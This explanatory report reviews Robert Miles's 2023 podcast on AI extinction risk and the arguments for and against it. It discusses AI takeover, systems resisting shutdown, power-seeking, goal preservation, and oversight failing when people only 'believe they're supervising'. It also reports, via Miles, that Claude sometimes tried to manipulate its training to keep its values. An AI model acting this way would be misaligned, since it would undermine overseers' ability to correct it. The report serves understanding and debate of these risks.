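# Robert Miles on Machine Learning Street Talk (2023): the debate over AI extinction risk

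## The episode, its speakers and its audience

Existential risk (x-risk) is the risk that something wipes out humanity, or that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk, and in 2023 their worry spread from specialist forums to the general news. On 21 May that year, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a long conversation on the subject, titled "There is a good chance this kills everyone". The guest was Robert Miles, a British science communicator who explains AI safety on YouTube.

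### The conversation

The episode runs for two hours and two minutes. The show notes, Machine Learning Street Talk's *ROBERT MILES* (2023), list only Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar as the panel. The sponsor was Numerai, which runs a tournament where data scientists use its data to predict the stock market.

The notes include a timed list of chapters but no transcript. The list shows which subjects came up, in what order and for how long, but not who said what. This report therefore takes Miles's reasoning from his other interviews and the objections from people who have stated them publicly.

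After the sponsor's message, the conversation spends thirteen and a half minutes on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It then turns to the physical limits of what AI could do, the pace of progress, an AI arms race, hybrids of human and machine, and the definition of intelligence. A chapter on conflict and cooperation between AI and people starts fifty minutes in and is as long as the opening one. The second hour moves faster. It covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), a comparison with the Moon landing, funding, regulation and human values. More theoretical topics follow, including emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. The only paper in the notes, Rylan Schaeffer's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, is relevant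 to that chapter. The last twelve minutes cover criticism of the x-risk community, the theory of utility functions and a public question-and-answer project that Miles works on.

### Miles and his hosts

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. He told Liron Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that he concluded as an undergraduate that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible, would probably arrive in his lifetime, and "would not go well by default". AGI is a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. He started a PhD because research seemed like the way to help. His topic was AI but not neural networks, and few academic computer scientists were discussing the danger at the time.

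He had meanwhile begun to appear on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, where his videos on AI safety did well. Shapira says Miles left his PhD in 2011 to work on communication full time, but Miles says the idea that he could do this for a living came "very gradually". He recalls that his own channel had about a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views, because Computerphile's audience subscribed without watching anything first. He also narrates the animated channel Rational Animations. He told Shapira that he has more recently moved some of his attention from the technical questions to what people do about them.

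Miles also told Shapira that he normally avoids interviews because he is much less coherent when he cannot write and edit his words beforehand. This is a reason not to give too much weight to any one phrase from two hours of unscripted talk, including the headline.

The episode closes with a public project, the AI Safety FAQ, a website that answers common questions. It developed partly on LessWrong, a forum where people had been discussing AI risk for years. Miles posted threads there inviting questions about AGI safety, "especially basic ones"; the July 2022 thread drew 132 comments. He also announced a fellowship for writing answers, the site's soft launch as AI Safety Info, and a chatbot. The episode's final chapter covers building a conversation agent from an AI safety dataset. The dataset is presumably the Alignment Research Dataset, which Miles has pointed other forum users to.

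Scarfe runs Machine Learning Street Talk, and Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, appears regularly. At the time of the episode they were joint chief technology officers of XRAI Glass. Machine Learning Street Talk (2020) promised its audience the main ideas in AI "with the hype surgically removed", and its guests that year included Gary Marcus and Walid Saba, both critics of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

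The hosts had also discussed alignment before. Part of a September 2020 episode covered the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace. That November, Scarfe had two conversations with Connor Leahy, a founder of the research group EleutherAI, and Duggar joined the second. According to the notes to the first, Machine Learning Street Talk's *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm* (2020), Leahy believes AI "will go wrong by default", which is nearly the phrase Miles uses. The chapters of that episode also overlap heavily with those of the 2023 episode. Both cover the definition of intelligence, utility functions, interpretability, regulation, and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Scarfe, at least, had therefore already discussed much of the argument when he spoke with Miles.

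### Spring 2023

The audience for it had changed since 2020. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable large language model available to the public. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions. Within days Miles said on Computerphile that he feared a race between AI developers, as lethalintelligence recalls in *Curb your AI safety*. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers.

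The Miles episode came out three weeks after that. Nine days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The claim had sounded eccentric when Leahy made it on the same show, but Hinton signed the statement, and so did the heads of three companies building AI systems: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

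### The audience

Little reaction to the episode itself is on record. *Large Street Talk Models*, a post on the community site MetaFilter on 16 June 2023, recommended it alongside the show's interviews with the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the linguist Noam Chomsky, but offered no opinion of any of the three.

Better evidence exists for the size of Miles's overall following. His channel had 145,000 subscribers in March 2024, and its most popular video had about 600,000 views, according to the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024). In September 2025, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) estimated how much time people spend watching AI safety channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that an average viewer watches, which they assumed to be 33%. For Miles, this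 gave about 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or some 530,000 hours, over roughly ten years.

That is a measure of time, which cannot be converted into a number of people without data on how much each person watched. Miles had not yet supplied his own data when the estimate appeared. The 33% is a guess, though a fair one for edited videos, since another creator's records showed 30–35%. Viewers watch a smaller share of podcasts. A creator who disputed the estimates in the comments reported an average of 12% for the most popular podcasts on that creator's own channel. If the same rate held for the Miles episode, an average view would last about fifteen minutes and end during the opening chapter on alignment.

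Abramovitch and Austin also asked about fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch had met most of the fifty at gatherings in San Francisco, where interest in AI safety is unusually high. The creator who disputed the figures attributed the result to Miles starting earliest and showing his face on screen. The survey is decent evidence that Miles has influenced people who went into the field, but almost no evidence of what the wider public thought of him.

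### The argument in four premises

Miles's case in his interviews is cumulative, and people who reject it often reject different parts. Neither Miles nor the show set it out in the form reconstructed below. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some people use a stricter definition. For example, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) describes systems that could outperform all humans at every such task. An agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on some goal.

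1. AI can far exceed us. Human intelligence is nowhere near the limit of what is possible, and engineers can build a superintelligence.
2. It will pursue goals. A superintelligence will be an agent, or will behave like one.
3. Those goals will conflict with ours by default. Unless someone solves the alignment problem, what the system pursues will differ from what people want, in ways that matter.
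4. We will fail to prevent this. People will neither align such a system in time, nor refrain from building it, nor keep control of it once it exists.

Conclusion: AI will kill everyone, or will permanently take the future out of human hands.

The argument depends more on competence than on how "intelligence" is defined, and Miles is relaxed about definitions. In Machine Ethics' *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* he describes AI as getting computers to do what people had thought only human minds could do. He points out that people stop using the label once a machine does the job routinely, so nobody calls a combine harvester a crop-harvesting robot. The argument is that if a system is much better than people at planning, persuading and inventing, and its goals are incompatible with theirs, people should expect to lose. This requires both the first and third premises, because people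 would welcome a superintelligence that shared their goals, and the owners of a weak system with bad goals could switch it off.

Sorting the chapters by their titles gives a rough idea of where the conversation spent its time.

| Premise | Chapters that bear on it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI can far exceed us | Limits of capabilities and physics; progress and timelines; human-machine hybrids; defining intelligence; cognitive horizon; emergent abilities | 34 |
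| It will pursue goals | Anthropomorphic language and intelligent agents; utility functions | 4 |
| Its goals will conflict with ours | Conflict and cooperation; human values; cooperation and allyship; orthogonality and goal preservation | 22 |
| We will fail to prevent this | Arms race; interpretability (two chapters); funding; regulation | 22 |

The opening chapter on alignment probably touches all four steps, so the small figure for goals may be misleading. Miles does not treat that step as trivial. His interview on Clearer Thinking, *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), covered why it is so hard to write down what we want as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher expected numbers.

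The episode's title refers only to "a good chance", so the premises need to be likely, not certain. Multiplying their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold, gives the probability of the conclusion. Someone who gives every step 80% gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 56% a step the result is about 10%, and at 97% a step it is about 90%. Those last two results are the ends of the range in which Shapira places Miles's own P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People can therefore disagree much more about the conclusion than about any single step. The calculation also covers only this one route to disaster, so someone who rejects a premise may still worry about others, such as people using AI to start a war.

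### Criticism of the x-risk community

The chapter on criticism of "X-risk and Alignment Communities" lasts about three minutes. Some of the more searching criticism has come from people who share the community's priorities. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. That book, by the institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, is the best-known statement of the case above. Garfinkel still considered AI safety and governance high priorities, so the work may be worth doing even if its most famous justification is weak.

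Other sympathetic critics distrust the method more than any premise. A long chain of reasoning built from imprecise concepts, such as "goal" and "intelligence", may be much less reliable than the confidence attached to each step suggests, and multiplying percentages doesn't fix that. There may also be a selection effect, because people who find arguments for catastrophe persuasive spend years looking for more of them and passing them on, while those who find them weak tend to leave. Both points are reasons to be wary of very high estimates of the risk and to give some weight to informed people who never joined the discussion, though neither shows that a premise is false.

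Miles accepted part of this. When Shapira suggested that the early LessWrong community had been arrogant about conventional ways of doing things, Miles used the example of cassava to show that a practice can be right even when its defenders have no good argument for it. In many places people wash the root far more times than is needed to make it taste fine, and many of them cannot say why, but anyone who skips the extra washing is poisoned over several years. Miles said the community's attempt to reason better looked "pitiful" compared with its aspirations but "pretty good" compared with most other groups.

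Miles also complains that people discuss possible human extinction in the tone of an academic conference, though he considers it an emergency. Shapira's notes to the interview call this the "missing mood". Miles conceded that his own measured manner might leave something out, and that perhaps somebody ought to be "running around screaming".

The next chapter of the 2023 episode, on the "fusion" of AI communities and on addressing biases, lasts 38 seconds. Its title probably refers to the divide between researchers who study the harm AI systems already do, such as discrimination, and those who study extinction risk. The two groups have often competed for attention, and each has accused the other of focusing on the wrong problem. Their technical problems partly overlap, since a system that discriminates against job applicants and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would both be doing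 something their designers did not intend.

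## How far machine intelligence could exceed human intelligence

The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from the premise that AI can far exceed human intelligence. People who dispute this premise are often disputing different claims, because "intelligence" has at least three meanings in the debate, and a system can do very well by one and badly by another.

### Three meanings of intelligence

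In everyday use, intelligence means skill, or how well a system performs at some range of tasks. Most benchmarks measure this. The AI researcher François Chollet rejects this definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. By this standard, a chess program that needed millions of practice games is less intelligent than a child who plays decently after fifty, even if the program always wins. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that both definitions have weaknesses. Definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's tests may measure only aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

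The remaining meaning is the power to steer the world towards a goal. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. The chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard towards checkmate better than any person can, but it can't steer anything else. Speaking to Machine Ethics in 2021, Miles used Stockfish as an example and suggested thinking of a general AI as a narrow one whose domain is physical reality instead of chess.

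The extinction argument depends on this last meaning. Skill at isolated tasks is not enough, since Stockfish plays chess better than any human and is not dangerous. Efficient learning is not strictly necessary. A system could gain the same abilities slowly, from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. Efficient learning would help, though, because taking control from humanity would involve many situations that no training data covers.

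In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals confuses it with power. By that definition, Patel points out, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust that make other people cooperate, and physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

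This is a good reason not to infer danger directly from a test score, but it is a weaker objection to the premise itself. One reader replied that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Patel's own example suggests that intelligence leads to power mainly through groups, such as the one these copies would form.

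### Limits on what thinking can achieve

Physics limits any machine, however clever. No signal travels faster than light, and computation uses energy and gives off heat. Some problems also take more steps than any computer could complete. For chess on a board of n by n squares, the number of steps needed to find perfect play provably grows exponentially with n. Weather is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring today's atmosphere ruin a forecast within weeks.

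The need for experiments may be the most serious limit. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug is safe over five years has to give it to people and wait five years. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* accepts that good prediction often takes this kind of work, such as building an apparatus and discovering halfway through that it needs stronger magnets.

Miles accepts that perfect generality is impossible. He told Machine Ethics that a perfectly general agent would have to succeed in every possible environment, including one so chaotic that its actions had no reliable effects. But an agent only has to work in our universe, which he called "very optimisable" because causes have regular effects and the past is a decent guide to the future.

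A limit on machine intelligence would protect people only if it were close to human level. The chess program Stockfish cannot play perfectly, but it still beats every human. The human brain runs on about twenty watts, has to fit through a birth canal, and sends signals along its fastest nerve fibres at roughly 120 metres a second, restrictions that engineers who build computers do not face.

In 2025, Shapira asked Miles how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Miles began by observing that we already know of physical systems that can do far more than one person can, such as "a large number of humans". Shapira mentioned the Apollo programme. Miles then asked him to imagine a project of that size in which everyone had the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann. That project would be even more powerful, and it would not require any kind of thought deeper than people have already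 managed.

Miles finds an argument from evolution most compelling. He thinks humans are probably the least intelligent species that could develop a technological civilisation. Culture changes much faster than biology, so if a less intelligent ancestor had been able to start a civilisation, it would have done so, and its members "would be the ones having this conversation". He allows for a delay of perhaps hundreds of thousands of years, but not the millions that evolution needs to change an organism substantially. Humans should therefore be near the bottom of the range of minds that can do science.

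Neither argument is decisive. A crowd achieves much of what it does with hands and factories, and an AI trying to overpower humanity would have to beat the whole crowd, not just one member. The evolutionary argument weakens if something other than intelligence, such as an unstable climate or a sparse population, held our ancestors back. Even if it succeeds, it shows only where people stand in the range of intelligence, not how far that range extends.

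Shapira raised the possibility that people have already made the easy gains, so a much smarter system would achieve little more. Miles replied, "This argument works very well in 1200." He could imagine a world with such a low limit only as one where geniuses could not solve useful problems that had defeated everyone else. Miles seems right. The benefits of greater intelligence could start to fall off sharply at the human level, but that would be a strange coincidence.

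The argument about experiments is stronger, as a reason to expect slower progress. A machine could run many trials at once, learn more from each and connect published results that nobody has put together, but it could not finish a five-year trial in a week. How much this delay would protect people depends on whether a system would need new experimental science before it became dangerous. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks it might not. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

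### Emergent abilities

Emergent abilities worried safety researchers because advances beyond the human level would be more alarming if people couldn't see them coming. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that nobody can predict these abilities, which appear suddenly in larger models, by extrapolating from the performance of smaller ones. A new model might then have a dangerous ability that earlier models showed no sign of.

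Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo dispute this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the one paper in the episode's show notes. They argue that apparent jumps in ability often come from the way researchers score the models' answers. Schaeffer first posted the paper on 28 April 2023, three weeks before the episode came out, and it later won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

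A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
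|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

As models grow, the last column shows steady progress, while the middle column shows almost none for a long time and then a leap, even though both columns are scores for the same answers.

The general version of the paper's argument starts from scaling laws, under which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) has an error per token of (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of a correct token is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α). If an answer counts only when all k of its tokens are correct, the score is about pᵏ, which bends sharply as the model grows when k is large. The number of wrong tokens is about k(1 − p), which has no such bend. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent,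 but the formula reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

The researchers tested the explanation on four models in the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, ability at the longer sums seemed to appear suddenly. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the jump became a gradual rise. With too few questions, a success rate of one in a thousand looks like zero, so they also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

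Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases of emergence that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under a metric that gave partial credit for the probability placed on the right option. Finally, the team deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it before, by using a metric harsh enough to make the ability to reconstruct pictures seem to appear suddenly.

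Together these results strongly suggest that many of the reported jumps were artefacts of measurement. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) also point out that models can often complete a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, and that this general skill is easy to mistake for a specific new ability. The arithmetic tests above carry this risk because each prompt contained two examples.

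Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further in its account of the Schaeffer paper, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", but that conclusion does not follow. For many purposes the harsh metric is the one that matters, because a program with one wrong token may not run. The leap in usefulness is then real even if the underlying progress was gradual. Long tasks also magnify small errors in a forecast. With a hundred-token answer, 98% accuracy per token gives a 13% chance of complete success, and 99% gives 37%, so an error of one percentage point in forecasting per-token accuracy changes the predicted chance of success by a factor of nearly three.

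Researchers also can't track progress towards an ability that nobody has thought to test. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim to particular tasks and families of models, and they knew the right answers in advance. A new training method may make earlier performance curves irrelevant.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 2023 a sceptic could reasonably say that language models imitated the reasoning in their training data and would fail at long, original arguments, but the proof has answered that doubt.

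The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that dozens of people had compiled the code, that the code proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

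The episode's chapter on the "cognitive horizon" was about the limits of human intelligence, and this proof illustrates one such limit. According to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the written-out argument is more than 250,000 pages long. The article reports that Alpöge set the direction and Claude supplied the crucial chain of steps. Mathematicians could be certain the proof was right before any of them had read it. People may yet come to understand it, because some of the difficulty was its length. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version to 76,000 lines.

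Mathematics suits machines unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check every attempt. The proof is therefore much weaker evidence about AI's ability to design drugs or win over a parliament, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. It also doesn't show how efficiently AI learns. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but holds that current models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive at ordinary jobs as a result.

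### People working with machines

Alpöge and Claude worked as a team, so perhaps AI should be measured against people who use it rather than people without it, which is a more hopeful comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as "a separate species". If AI remains a tool, every advance in it also makes its users more capable, and they never fall behind.

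Chess is a less comforting precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player with a chess program could outplay the program alone. Then the programs improved until the human partner had little to add.

Miles expects something similar in AI research. He told Shapira that a human in the loop limits how much faster the work can go, and that the limit depends on how long a system runs between checks. A researcher who looks at the code every two minutes is still in charge of it, but a system that works for a month before checking in could finish an entire research project. Miles thinks people may end up "believing that they're supervising" work that is too extensive for them to follow. Rival teams also have a reason to check less often, because it lets them move faster.

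A human-machine team may therefore keep pace in what it produces even if its human members no longer understand how it produces it. Keeping pace in this way offers little protection against the outcome Miles fears, because that outcome depends on who is in control.

### When it might happen

Miles said in 2022 that AGI was about ten years away. Three years later he told Shapira that seven more years seemed plausible, and that fewer than seven was more likely than more than seven.

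Forecasters still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a probability of around 20% to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Christiano estimates that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

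Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can improve itself through software alone. Computer chips and real-world data would stay fixed, but each generation of AI would use them more efficiently and so build a better successor. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil does not think the evidence shows that this loop would run for long. His doubt resembles the objection about experiments, applied to AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

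Even the more cautious forecast has moved earlier. In April 2025, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) gave the timelines of Erdil and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, as 2045 or later. Nineteen months on, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, though the two milestones may not be identical. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that either one is high enough for civilisation to need a plan.

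## Whether advanced AI would pursue goals that conflict with ours

The next two premises of the extinction argument are that a superintelligence will pursue goals and that, by default, those goals will conflict with human ones.

### What it means for software to have a goal

"Wants" and "goals" are words for human states of mind, and many people object that applying them to software gives it a psychology it doesn't have. Bostrom, one of the best-known advocates of the extinction argument, partly agrees. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) warns against projecting human motives onto machines, as when people say that the car didn't want to start. Bostrom worries that this habit makes people too relaxed. Someone who imagines an AI as a very clever person may expect it to be curious or kind, but an artificial mind need not care about anything that evolved creatures care about.

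The usual reply to the objection is that you can predict what a system will do without taking a view on its inner life. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2008 lecture. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether it runs on neural networks or anything else. A practical test is to block the system's route to an outcome. If it keeps finding other routes to the same outcome, you can predict the outcome even when you can't predict the route.

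The chess engine Stockfish passes this test. Its opponent can't guess its next move but can safely bet on the result, and "it is trying to win" explains why briefly and accurately. Yet Stockfish never resists anyone who switches it off, because it searches only through chess moves, and none of those affect its power supply. A system that reliably steers toward a goal won't protect itself unless it also models the world that contains its hardware and operators.

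Language models are a harder case. By itself, a model produces a probability for each possible next token, and it can write like a saint or a murderer. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program gives the model a task, the model writes a command, and the program executes the command and shows the model the result. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. The combined system often works around obstacles, but its target comes mostly from the task description and changes with the next one. It can therefore pass the test on every task without having a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

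### Utility functions

One argument that capable systems would become consistent pursuers of goals starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes with known probabilities. The ranking has to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
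- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability above zero, and C otherwise, to the same gamble with B in place of A.

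The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where each outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

An agent that violates transitivity is vulnerable to a money pump. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose this person will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city. Starting in New York, they pay to move to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York, and have lost $30. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would look for all such weaknesses in itself, including ones nobody was exploiting yet, and would end up behaving like the rational agent of economic theory.

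This argument is much weaker than it looks, because the theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms and gives no reason to think that training produces one. The threat of exploitation may not produce one either. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or if it refuses to bet, and the same seems true of inconsistent preferences.

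More importantly, the theorem puts no limit on what the utility function values. A system that assigned 1 to every future in which it obeys an order to shut down, and 0 to every other future, would satisfy all four axioms. If an outcome can be a whole history of the world, any behaviour, even that of an inert object, maximises some utility function, because one can assign 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. The danger therefore has to come from what a system values rather than from its satisfying the axioms.

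### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be paired with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The thesis therefore rejects the hopeful view that anything clever enough would have to work out that killing people is wrong, and so wouldn't do it.

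Bostrom allows for a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't require moral scepticism, because intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack the abilities needed to understand them.

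The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom notes that this doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. A superintelligence could be devoted to human welfare or to calculating pi, and the thesis doesn't imply that people are more likely to build one than the other. Bostrom also thinks the pi calculator is probably easier to build. That guess has held up less well than the thesis, because language models learn detailed information about human values from text, though a system can have that information without acting on it.

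### Instrumental convergence and goal preservation

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. If this is true, we could predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if it could have almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these shared tendencies "drives" and argues that they will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so if it were capable enough, it would try to stop anyone from doing that. It would also try to get more computers, because they would help it play better, and it would have no built-in reason to care whom it hurt in the process.

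Bostrom's list is similar: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. But he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to file tax returns, but most people file them because failing to would interfere with everything else they want.

An agent with a modest goal might still use far more resources than the goal seems to require. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because each check slightly raises the probability of success. It would stop only if checking had a downside or something else mattered more to it.

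Goal preservation follows from the same reasoning, because an agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a defeated system might accept altered goals if the alternative was destruction, and an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would make deals with it. People also change their own values deliberately, as when someone who isn't fond of children decides to have one, expecting to love it. Miles told Shapira that goal preservation has already appeared in experiments, in which Anthropic's model Claude sometimes tried to manipulate its training so that its values would not change.

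### Whether training would produce dangerous goals

A small calculation shows why many theorists expect AI systems to resist shutdown. Suppose a system can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. The four states are then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best with probability 1/4 and staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on offered 99 states instead of three, it would be best with probability 99/100.

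Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. They considered every way of assigning a set of rewards to the states and showed that at least as many assignments favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. In the example, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and 18 favour staying on.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such results show much less than people assume. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the example above, replacing the one shutdown state with ten such states would make Dreamland the best choice with probability 10/13, or about 77%, although the system would be just as harmless there as when shut down. One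 could reply that a sensible system would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then the rewards would no longer be independent, and we could no longer predict what the system will do by counting states.

Thorstad also objects that training, like a person's upbringing, does not set goals at random. Most ways of shuffling a person's values would produce a monster, but someone who values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not come close to having those numbers reversed.

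Advocates of the extinction argument also have to show that AI systems would probably seek power, and would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Showing that power is useful isn't enough. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. Slightly wrong goals may not make a system dangerous. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

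These are good objections to any attempt to derive catastrophe from mathematics alone, but they don't show that training instils the right goals. A process can be far from random and still miss its target. Evolution selected human ancestors for reproduction over millions of years, yet, as Miles pointed out to Shapira, sperm banks have to pay their donors. If people cared about reproduction itself, they would pay tens of thousands of dollars to donate. Instead, they care about a collection of things that used to lead to reproduction. Miles guesses that advanced AI will similarly care about a strange mixture of things that accompanied high scores in training.

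Small versions of this problem exist. Thorstad describes a system that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests, but argues that such failures come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. Given the aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o told Thorstad that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, though this shows only how the model answered when asked.

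### The July 2026 incident

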